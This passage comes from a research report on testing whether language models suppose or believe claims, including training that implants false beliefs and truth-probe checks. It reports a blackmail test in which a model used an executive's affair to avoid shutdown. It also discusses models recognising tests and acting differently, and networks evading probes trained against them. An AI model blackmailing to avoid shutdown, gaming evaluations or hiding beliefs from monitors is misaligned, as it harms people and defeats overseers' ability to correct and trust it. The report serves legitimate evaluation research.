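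Adding documents about the same few claims helped much less. In a separate test with 40 claims, the rate without citation rose only from 0.21 with one document per claim to 0.32 with 500. A model trained on hundreds of documents per claim can learn those claims, but it needs many different claims to learn that the tag is what matters.

The original and the trained model receive the same sentence in the same place. The original model treats it as a claim made in the prompt, while the trained model mostly treats it as background knowledge, because the text that followed such sentences in training asserted them without attribution. Whether a network treats a claim as somebody's premise or as background knowledge therefore depends on the kind of text that followed such claims in training, not on the claim's position in the input.

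The results depend on the details of that text. In an early version, Sutradhar and Roger trained on short answers that followed the tagged claim without any reasoning. The model acted on the claim in 90% of cases but cited the prompt more often, because its training had no examples of reasoning that treated a tagged claim as background knowledge. In another version, they left out the ordinary instructions and trained on documents alone. The false belief then carried over to prompts with no tag, and the model scored 0.56 on a measure where models trained in the usual way on a single claim scored 0.10. The examples with no tag serve the same function as the blank queries in the GFlowNet example.

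### Where the tag falls short of ordinary training

Sutradhar and Roger compared the tagged model with 25 models they had trained in the usual way, each on one false claim. The tagged model used the claim nearly as often as those models did on questions about consequences and rough numerical estimates. In practical tasks, such as debugging a program, it cited the prompt much more than they did. It also abandoned the claim more easily when a question presupposed the truth or the user insisted that reliable sources disagreed.

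Its results were weaker on every test for events after the knowledge cutoff. This reverses the earlier pattern, in which documents implanted such claims easily and the harder probe did not detect them. Sutradhar and Roger explain that the model has no prior knowledge of the event, so it attributes the claim to the prompt. The result also complicates the previous section's suggestion that plausible suppositions are the hardest to keep separate from the facts, because an unfamiliar event may be plausible even though the model could have got it only from the prompt.

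To reduce the citations, the researchers added reinforcement learning. Another model read each response, including the reasoning, and rewarded it only if it acted on the claim and never named the prompt as its source. Belief rates rose and, on some tests, matched those from ordinary document training. But the criterion for the reward is almost the same as the definition of the belief rate, and Sutradhar and Roger warn that the model may have learned to stop mentioning the tag without believing the claim any more than before. In an early attempt, 17% of the rewarded responses were not genuine cases of belief.

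### Reading falsity from the activations

Because a model's words could mislead here, Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs of disbelief in its activations. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates a middle-layer activation into words by using a linear map to estimate its effect on the model's final output. At each of several middle layers, they counted how many of the ten strongest words meant something like "false", "wrong" or "mistaken". The following averages come from the end of the tag, where the model has read the whole claim.

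| Model and claim in the tag | Falsity words |
|---|---|
| Original model, false claim | 0.534 |
| Original model, true claim | 0.007 |
| Model trained on one false claim, that claim | 0.006 |
| Model trained on one false claim, a different false claim | 0.324 |
| Tag-trained model, unseen false claim | 0.013 |
| Tag-trained model, true claim | 0.010 |

The original model represents a false claim as false even though it may then answer as if the claim were true, as a model should when it is supposing something. The tag-trained model loses this sign of falsity, so a tagged falsehood looks the same as a tagged truth.

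The lens was fitted to the original model, so it might have missed information that training had moved. The researchers therefore fitted a new lens to each trained model, and the gap between false and true claims was still at most 0.004. The reading was also low before reinforcement learning, when no reward had yet penalised mentioning the prompt.

Still, the reading is less informative about individual claims. Before reinforcement learning, a claim's falsity reading did not correlate with whether the model defended the claim through two rebuttals (rank correlation 0.03), perhaps partly because nearly all the readings were close to zero. After reinforcement learning, the correlation was −0.37, so the model abandoned claims with higher readings more often. The lens also detects disbelief only when it is expressed in particular words. A model could represent a claim as coming from the prompt,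 and treat it differently for that reason, without activating any word for "false".

### Belief that ends with the prompt

By the working definition, the tag-trained model supposes its tagged claims. The test claims were absent from its training, so its weights don't contain them and give it no basis for asserting them once the tag is removed. This is the first mark of a supposition.

Within a single query, though, the tag-trained model behaves about half the time as if it believes the false claim. A model that treated the claim only as a premise should still call it inaccurate when asked. Sutradhar and Roger asked their models whether the tagged claim was accurate, then objected twice to any "yes". The original model maintained the false claim to the end in 0.6% of conversations, the tag-trained model in 47%, and the version with reinforcement learning in 55%.

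This may be harmless in a predictor that answers one question at a time, because the operator can remove the tag and ask again. It would matter for a query that needs both the hypothesis and the facts. Suppose the tag contains N, the claim that nobody publishes a forecast about the bank, and a user asks how much the real risk of a run (0.391) differs from the risk under N (0.10). A model that treats the tag as knowledge would probably give 0.10 for both, since it no longer distinguishes the real case from the supposed one. The Scientist AI's chains of reasoning could have the same problem, because some steps have to drop a hypothesis that others keep.

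Removing the tag also doesn't undo all the effects of training. For false statements in a system prompt without a tag, the falsity reading fell from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained ones. The training made the models less sceptical of prompts in general. When asked whether invented entities such as the "Ondari River" were real, the original model gave an average probability of 0.008, compared with 0.116 for the tag-trained model and 0.343 for the models trained in the usual way on a single claim. The tag therefore did less damage than putting one false claim into the weights. Two higher learning rates produced the same belief with the tag but also raised belief without it.

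A larger model responded differently to the same training. Qwen3.6-27B acted on about 90% of tagged claims after training on 1,000 or 4,000 of them, but it did so without citing the prompt in at most 20% of cases. It behaved more like someone who supposes a claim and says so. Sutradhar and Roger think that more capable models may be harder to convince because they have stronger prior knowledge and are better at noticing conflicts, but they don't know whether training on more claims would overcome this.

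The researchers do not claim that the model believes statements about its own situation, which include the kind of hypothesis that self-exclusion needs. They had the larger model, after reinforcement learning, play an email assistant that finds out an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. With no added statement, the model used the affair for blackmail in 13 of 120 runs. When the researchers added a statement that the mailbox was a live corporate account, the count was 8 with the statement in the tag, 13 with it elsewhere in the system prompt and 20 with it in the user's message. These differences are too small to show a clear effect. Even without the statement, the model had rarely said that the scenario was a test, so there was little disbelief to remove.

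## Tests that would show which one a network learned

A network that answers correctly "given N" may be conditioning on N, treating N as imposed, or already believing N. A network trained on human writing might instead report what a person who believed N would say, without changing its own belief about N. Because supposing a claim imitates believing it, most of these reports will match the answers of a network that conditions on N.

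To tell these four apart, a tester needs questions that they answer differently. The numbers here come from the bank example, where N is the claim that nobody publishes a forecast, and a customer is 500 times as likely to quote from a forecast if one exists. In the table below, the conditioner treats every supplied hypothesis as learned and the intervener treats every one as imposed, whatever the wording. The reporter models a person who, like the false believer, gives N a probability of 0.9999.

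| Query | Conditioner | Intervener | False believer | Reporter | Cannot separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run, given N | 0.10 | 0.175 | 0.10 | 0.10 | conditioner, false believer, reporter |
| Run, with N left out | 0.391 | 0.391 | 0.10 | 0.391 | conditioner, intervener, reporter |
| N, with N left out | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9999 | 0.05 | conditioner, intervener, reporter |
| Bank sound, given N | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | conditioner, false believer, reporter |
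| N, after one quotation, with N left out | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.952 | 0.0001 | conditioner, intervener, reporter |
| Run, given not N | 0.406 | 0.40 | 0.406 | 0.406 | all four, in practice |
| P(N)P(R given N) + P(not N)P(R given not N) | 0.391 | 0.389 | 0.10 | 0.391 | all four match their own answer for a run with N left out, the intervener to within 0.002 |
| Run, given N and then two quotations | 0.10 | 0.175 | 0.10 | 0.394 | conditioner, false believer |
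| "What probability do you usually give N?", given N | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | conditioner and intervener; false believer and reporter |

Three of these questions are enough to identify all four candidates, if the candidates are as tidy as the table assumes. Asking for N with N left out exposes the false believer, and asking about soundness under N exposes the intervener. The reporter gives itself away when two customers quote the forecast while N is still in the query. A person who believed N at 0.9999 would change their mind after two quotations, so the reporter's estimate of a run climbs to 0.394. A network that supposes N holds it fixed and dismisses both quotations as forgeries. (If the reporter models someone who would never give up N, this question fails too.)

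### Causes, negations and sums

A well-trained network should behave like the conditioner or the intervener depending on what the user wants. A tester should therefore ask about soundness twice, once after "we have learned that nobody published a forecast" and once after "a court banned the forecast without looking at the books". The right answers are 0.8 and 0.5, but the false believer gives 0.8 both times. The language-model studies discussed below do not test whether answers change with the cause of a supposed claim. The nearest experiment is the earlier comparison of Do-PFN with Dont-PFN, but neither network could take both kinds of query.

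Replacing N with its negation does not separate any of the four, because answers of 0.40 and 0.406 are too close to tell apart in a noisy network. It does expose cruder failures, such as a network that ignores premises and returns 0.391 for both N and "not N". A network that reacts to any mention of a forecast might shift its answer in the same direction for both, much as some models reacted to a letter named by a predictor that was never right.

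The check on the sum is a weak test of which one a network learned. By the law of total probability, a coherent network's estimate of a run must equal the weighted average of its estimates given N and given "not N", where the weights are its own probabilities for each. The false believer passes because its beliefs are consistent. The intervener nearly passes. Its estimate under N is 0.075 too high for this check, but N has a weight of only 0.05, so the error adds about 0.004 to the sum. Its estimate under "not N" is slightly too low, which subtracts about 0.006 and leaves the sum about 0.002 below the right value.

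The weighted sum does detect a network into which N has leaked. Suppose a network gives N a probability of 0.05 and answers both conditional questions correctly, but gives a run a probability of 0.10 when nobody mentions N. The weighted sum of its conditional answers is 0.391, which conflicts with the 0.10.

*Truth-value judgment in language models* applied a related check to truth probes on versions of Llama 2 and OLMo with 7 or 13 billion parameters. A typical prompt described a picture of children playing in water, marked the description as correct or incorrect, and then stated that the children were wet. If the model relies on what the text states, marking the description as incorrect should lower the probe's reading for "wet". If it relies on its own estimate of whether the description is true, the marking should make no difference. In the bank example, a model that relies on the text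 gives 0.10 after N and 0.406 after "not N", while one that relies on its own estimate gives 0.391 both times. The study scores each probe against both patterns, and no probe that responds to premises can match both perfectly.

The probes generally responded to the premises, but also to unrelated sentences that should have had no effect. A tester who finds a small discrepancy in the sum should therefore repeat the check with an irrelevant sentence in place of N before concluding that N has leaked.

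### How much evidence an answer is worth

The quotation tests depend on how firmly a network holds N, and a probability alone doesn't show this. Someone who has seen one head in two tosses of an unfamiliar coin and someone who has seen twenty in forty may both give the next toss a 0.5 chance of heads. If it comes up heads, the first person should raise that estimate to 0.6 and the second only to 0.51.

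Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measure this difference in language models. They call the current prediction the content of a belief, and the number of new observations it is worth its weight. They first give a model information that implies some proportion of heads π, then add m new tosses with a proportion κ, and fit the model's final estimate as

estimate = c + a × π + S × κ.

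The weight is m × a/S, where m is the number of new tosses, a is how much of the old information survives, and S is how much the new tosses contribute. For an ideal observer who has seen 64 tosses and then sees 16 more, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82, so the weight is 64, equal to the number of earlier tosses.

The models did not behave like this observer. Across nine open-weight models of 8 to 397 billion parameters, 64 tosses had a weight of 20 to 53 when the prompt listed the outcomes and 9 to 151 when it gave only the totals. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. In a more direct comparison, Li and colleagues paired lists and totals whose estimates differed by at most 0.02, then added the same sixteen tosses to both. In five of six models, one estimate moved 1.6 to 2.5 times as far as the other.

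This makes a single quotation hard to interpret. For an ideal reasoner, about one and a half quotations would offset the false believer's odds of 9,999 to 1. A real network might output the same probability, but its answer could change after one quotation or stay the same after several, depending on how the tester words the evidence. It would help to run the same test on claims with a clearer status, such as a fact the network uses reliably and a claim it has only been told to suppose, and see which of them N resembles.

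The study also contains something close to the test for a reporter. In some prompts, Li and colleagues told the model to assume a particular probability of heads, then showed it sixteen tosses that suggested a different one. No model revised the assumption when asked for the expected number of heads in the next hundred tosses, but four did when asked for the probability of heads on the next toss. An ideal observer would derive both answers from the same probability. A network could therefore look like a supposer under one wording and a reporter under the other, so a tester who used only one wording would classify it with too much confidence.

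Li and colleagues also installed a belief by adding a vector to the model's activations, with no tosses in the text to support it. In two 8-billion-parameter models, sixteen new tosses removed most of the installed belief, while a neutral passage of similar length left it in place. A larger model kept the installed belief about as well as it kept a natural one. The right output immediately after such a change doesn't show whether the belief will last.

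Writing out the counts before answering brought three of the models close to the correct weighting, with 64 tosses worth 58 to 67 in either form. Li and colleagues infer that these models keep no record of how much evidence supports an answer and recover it by rereading the prompt. A model with a false belief in its parameters has no such text to reread. Li and colleagues did not test finetuned beliefs, but they propose comparing two models finetuned to make the same prediction, one on examples that resemble evidence and the other directly on the target probability. That comparison would show whether the fourth mark of a supposition, sensitivity to contrary evidence, depends on how a false belief got into the parameters.

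### Whether choices follow the stated probability

A network might assign N a probability of 0.05 and still choose as though N were true. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested how well a model's stated probabilities predict its decisions. They used 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a hidden-role party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they gave the model three prompts requesting a probability in some form and 13 requesting a decision.

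They then tried to explain all 16 responses with one hidden number z between 0 and 1, the model's supposed degree of belief. The chance that the model takes an action depends on z through

log-odds of acting = α + β × log-odds of z,

where α and β vary with the prompt and β is positive, so a stronger belief always makes the action more likely. By this criterion, a model has a belief to the extent that a single number, inferred from some of its responses, predicts the rest.

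For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of responses correctly about 80–95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A single stated probability accounted for over 90% of this predictive power in the best models, and much less in weak ones. Weaker models also made different decisions when the same problem was presented as a bet, a probability threshold or a pair of error costs. When it was a bet, they often acted only at a higher probability.

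For the bank, a tester could offer a bet that gains four points if there is a run and loses one otherwise, which is worth taking if the probability of a run exceeds 0.20. With N left out, the false believer declines and the other three accept. Under N, the tester could offer a bet that gains six points and still loses one otherwise, which lowers the threshold to 0.143. The intervener accepts because it puts the probability at 0.175, while the conditioner puts it at 0.10 and declines. Some models are reluctant to bet at all, so the tester should also offer bets on events unconnected with N.

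The method could be extended to suppositions by inferring one value of z from a run's responses with N in the query and another from those without it. The conditioner's responses require two values, 0.10 and 0.391, while 0.10 fits all of the false believer's. In a network with a leak, no single value would fit even the responses without N, because its statements and its bets would imply different values. This improves on the working definition of belief, which requires a network to use H "in its other answers" but doesn't specify how consistently. However, z measures only how well a belief predicts behaviour, not whether the belief is true.

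### Supposing that you are wrong

The sentence "It's raining but I don't believe it" is easy to suppose but absurd to assert. It is an example of Moore's paradox, which the philosopher G. E. Moore described in 1942. "N, and I believe not N" is at least as absurd to assert, but one can still suppose it, because it describes a speaker who is mistaken.

A tester might therefore write, "Suppose N, and suppose that you believe not N. How likely is a run?" The conditioner should answer 0.10, since its opinion has no effect on depositors who never see it. A network that answers as someone who believes N would must now simulate a person who sincerely holds both halves of the supposition. It might reply that the request is contradictory, or ignore one half.

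The choice of pronoun matters. If the query says "this system believes not N", a reporter that models some outside person can answer it correctly, since anyone can believe that a machine is wrong. The false believer can also answer 0.10, because it can suppose something about its own opinion without changing that opinion. So the Moorean query tests one way of imitating belief, and testers would need other questions to find a false belief.

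Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, gave 12 models sentences like Moore's, built from 200 simple claims such as "The side gate is closed". They told each model that a speaker had sincerely made the statement and asked whether it made sense. Overall, the models accepted these sentences less often than ordinary ones and more often than flat contradictions, as people do.

The researchers then changed the scenario so that Robin read "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet before adding that she didn't believe it. Acceptance rose by 53 percentage points when the models reasoned first and by 40 when they didn't. For a sentence that was never odd, the same change raised acceptance by only 6 and 15 points, respectively. The models evidently distinguish vouching for a claim from just saying it. People can also suppose a claim without vouching for it, but the experiment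 did not test supposition. It also tested only "I don't believe it", which is weaker than "I believe the opposite".

A further test suggests how the models got their answers. Zheng and colleagues asked them separately what Robin would say in various situations and which situations a given sentence might come from. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that a glass walkway is safe but cannot bring herself to believe it. Most models answered that she would call the walkway unsafe and would not utter Moore's sentence. But when given the sentence, many of the same models counted this situation as a possible source, so their judgement of the sentence did not follow from their own account of how people speak. Moore's name appeared in more than 89% of the reasoning traces from the Qwen models and Claude Haiku.

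These models apparently applied a rule from discussions of the paradox in their training data. A better test would use a less famous version, such as "Suppose N, and suppose you put the probability of N at 0.05", followed by a question with a numerical answer.

### What a truth probe can add

All the tests so far use only the network's answers. An interpretability test would look for signs that the network still represents N as false while it answers a query that supposes N. One trains a truth probe on plain true and false statements, gives the network such a query, and reads the probe at a restatement of N.

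If the probe reads N as "false", that would be strong evidence against false belief, but it would not separate the conditioner from the reporter, since both disbelieve N. A reading of "true" is ambiguous, because a network that supposes N has to represent both that N is improbable and that N holds for this question. *Truth-value judgment in language models* notes that a model might represent the ordinary and the conditional probability at different points, so the probe may have found only the conditional one.

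Probe readings are somewhat related to behaviour. Sturgeon and colleagues found that role-play hardly changed the readings, but they saw a larger change with emergent misalignment, in which finetuning on narrow bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. After Llama 3.3 70B was finetuned on bad medical advice, its readings for falsehoods about historical atrocities moved 0.28 of the way from false to true. The model defended false claims in 56% of challenges and reasoned from them 82% of the time. Role-playing models finetuned on in-character answers defended about 7% of claims whose readings were one standard deviation below average, and about 27% of claims whose readings were one standard deviation above. The correlation for individual claims was only 0.21, so a single reading is weak evidence.

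Interventions on the activations provide stronger evidence. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) gave Llama 3 8B a question preceded by false sentences. Intervening on the part of the activation that encodes truth tended to make the correct answer more probable. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, moving a premise along the truth direction changed the truth score the same probe gave the conclusion, which suggests that the direction plays some part in inference.

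To test for a supposition, a researcher could shift the network's representation of N from false towards true while it answers under N, then ask in the same text for the real risk of a run. If the probe reads what the network actually believes about N, the answer under N should stay at 0.10 and the real risk should fall from 0.391 towards 0.10. If neither answer changes, the network probably doesn't use what the probe reads.

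### Objections to probes

The most basic objection is that a probe may have learned something other than truth. *Truth-value judgment in language models* describes how Levinstein and Herrmann retested two well-known kinds of probe in 2023 and found that both kinds failed on negated statements, even when the training data contained negations. Part of the problem is that some probes are trained without labels, by requiring the scores of a statement and its negation to add up to 1. Any feature that flips under negation can meet this requirement, including "most people think so" and "the person in this story thinks so". A probe that had learned the second feature would score N as true in a reporter and so misclassify it as a false believer.

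*Social Priors* (2026) answers part of this. It fitted a probe once on Qwen3-32B and applied it unchanged to 15 finetuned models. The probe separated true from false statements with a score of 0.94 to 1.00, where guessing would give 0.5, and on the original statements it worked equally well for affirmative and negated ones. The study also negated the claims each model had learned to accept, which should lower their readings if the probe tracks truth and not the topic. To check whether truth was being confused with a character's opinion, Sturgeon and colleagues trained another probe to separate falsehoods the historical figure would have accepted from those the figure would have rejected. Its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction.

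Context is a more serious difficulty, because a supposition always adds context. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, defined a model's truth direction as the difference between its activations for a true and a false completion, then measured the angle between the directions with and without a relevant passage. In four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters, the two directions were nearly perpendicular in early layers and much closer in the middle ones, but they never coincided. The angle was larger when the passage contradicted what the model had learned, as a counterfactual supposition does, than when it agreed. At an angle of 60 degrees, a probe trained without context would register only half of the separation between true and false, and at 90 degrees none of it.

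Before relying on a probe, a tester should check that it works in the kind of text where it will be used. Sturgeon and colleagues did this when moving a probe from plain statements to chat prompts. In Llama 3.3 70B, it scored 0.92 at layer 56 but fell to chance at layers 24 to 30. Someone who had probed only the earlier layers might have concluded that the model no longer distinguished truth from falsehood. For suppositions, the tester would place familiar facts and falsehoods unrelated to N after "Suppose that N" and confirm that the probe still separates them.

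*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that researchers lack examples they can label with confidence, and that check doesn't fully solve this problem. To validate a probe that separates supposing from believing, researchers would need networks already known to do one or the other. Finetuning a false belief into a model doesn't provide such a network, because they must then establish that the model believes it, using the same questions as before. The paper also warns that the same behaviour can have different internal causes. In the extreme case, a huge table of stored responses could behave exactly like a network that supposes, yet contain nothing for a probe to find.

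The objection is weaker under this report's working definitions, which treat belief as a pattern of output. A tester can first label networks using the behavioural questions, then check whether a probe's results match those labels. The probe then offers an easier check for cases nobody has questioned thoroughly, but the behavioural answers take precedence if the two conflict. Someone who thinks belief requires a particular internal representation will not accept this approach, and for them the labelling problem remains.

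### Whose belief the test measures

"The network believes N" could refer to the weights, to the weights together with one conversation, or to a character the model is playing, and each calls for a different test. Opening a fresh conversation without N tests what the weights produce by default. Withdrawing N within the same conversation tests whether later answers in that conversation still rely on it. Telling the model to drop its role tests whether the belief belongs to the character.

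These tests can give different results for the same model. The model trained to treat tagged claims as knowledge had no basis for asserting a claim in a fresh conversation, which counts as supposing it under the first test. But it defended the claim about half the time within a conversation, which counts as partial belief under the second.

Smolin and Wilder measured how much answers differ between conversations with the same weights. They had two models reason about a case several times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. If a network reasons its way to 0.95 for N in half of its conversations and to 0.05 in the other half, the average of 0.5 doesn't describe any of them. A tester should therefore record the spread within and between conversations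 as well as the mean.

Role-play raises a further problem. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes prompts that cast Google's Gemini as a character with a reason to lie. When the researchers then told it to stop role-playing and describe itself, it almost always went back to describing itself as Gemini. This suggests it had never accepted the role as fact, but the paper leaves open whether it had any view on the matter before being asked. The question itself may have prompted the model to consider whether the role was true.

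For a stateless predictor like the Scientist AI, the thing to test is the weights plus one query. The distinction between supposition and belief matters again if the query contains a long chain of reasoning, because the predictor could start treating a supposition as a belief partway through, and a fresh query would not reveal this.

### Why training on a test weakens it

Passing a test is good evidence that a network is a supposer when non-supposers usually fail it. Suppose a network is equally likely to be a supposer or not, every supposer passes, and 5% of non-supposers pass. A pass then makes the odds 20 to 1 that the network is a supposer. If engineers train all their networks on the test until 90% of non-supposers pass too, a pass makes the odds only about 1.1 to 1.

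The training may have taught some of these networks to suppose N rather than believe it. In the GFlowNet example, queries without the hypothesis prevented the network from absorbing it, and asking again with N left out is the same kind of query. The best training against false belief is therefore also the most obvious test for it, and the test reveals less once engineers have trained the network on it. The network might have learned to keep N out of its other answers, or only to return 0.05 when asked directly about N.

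Engineers can reserve some kinds of question for testing. If they train on direct requests for probabilities, they can test with bets, with two quotations under N, or with the question about the network's usual opinion. They can also use a simulator to generate new banks with different numbers, so that remembered answers don't help. They must not use the reserved tests to choose between training runs, because if each non-supposer has a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one of twenty will pass.

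A network can learn to recognise even reserved questions as tests. When researchers showed Gemini 2.5 Pro prompts from a benchmark on lying and asked who would write them, it very often guessed an AI researcher. A network that recognises questions about banned forecasts as a test could answer them with special care and behave differently in ordinary use.

Training against a probe has the same effect. If engineers penalise a network whenever the probe classifies N as true, the network can reduce the penalty by ceasing to believe N or by representing N somewhere the probe doesn't measure. The finetuning on bad medical advice rotated Llama's truth direction by more than 50 degrees, although nothing in that training rewarded evasion. The original probe still detected the change, but penalising its output would favour changes it misses.

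Researchers sometimes want a model that conceals a belief so that they can practise detecting concealed beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that once the model stops revealing the belief in its answers, researchers can no longer confirm that the model still holds it. The paper suggests choosing beliefs that affect what the model does as well as what it says. In the bank example, researchers could train a network to deny N when asked, then check whether it still underprices insurance against a run.
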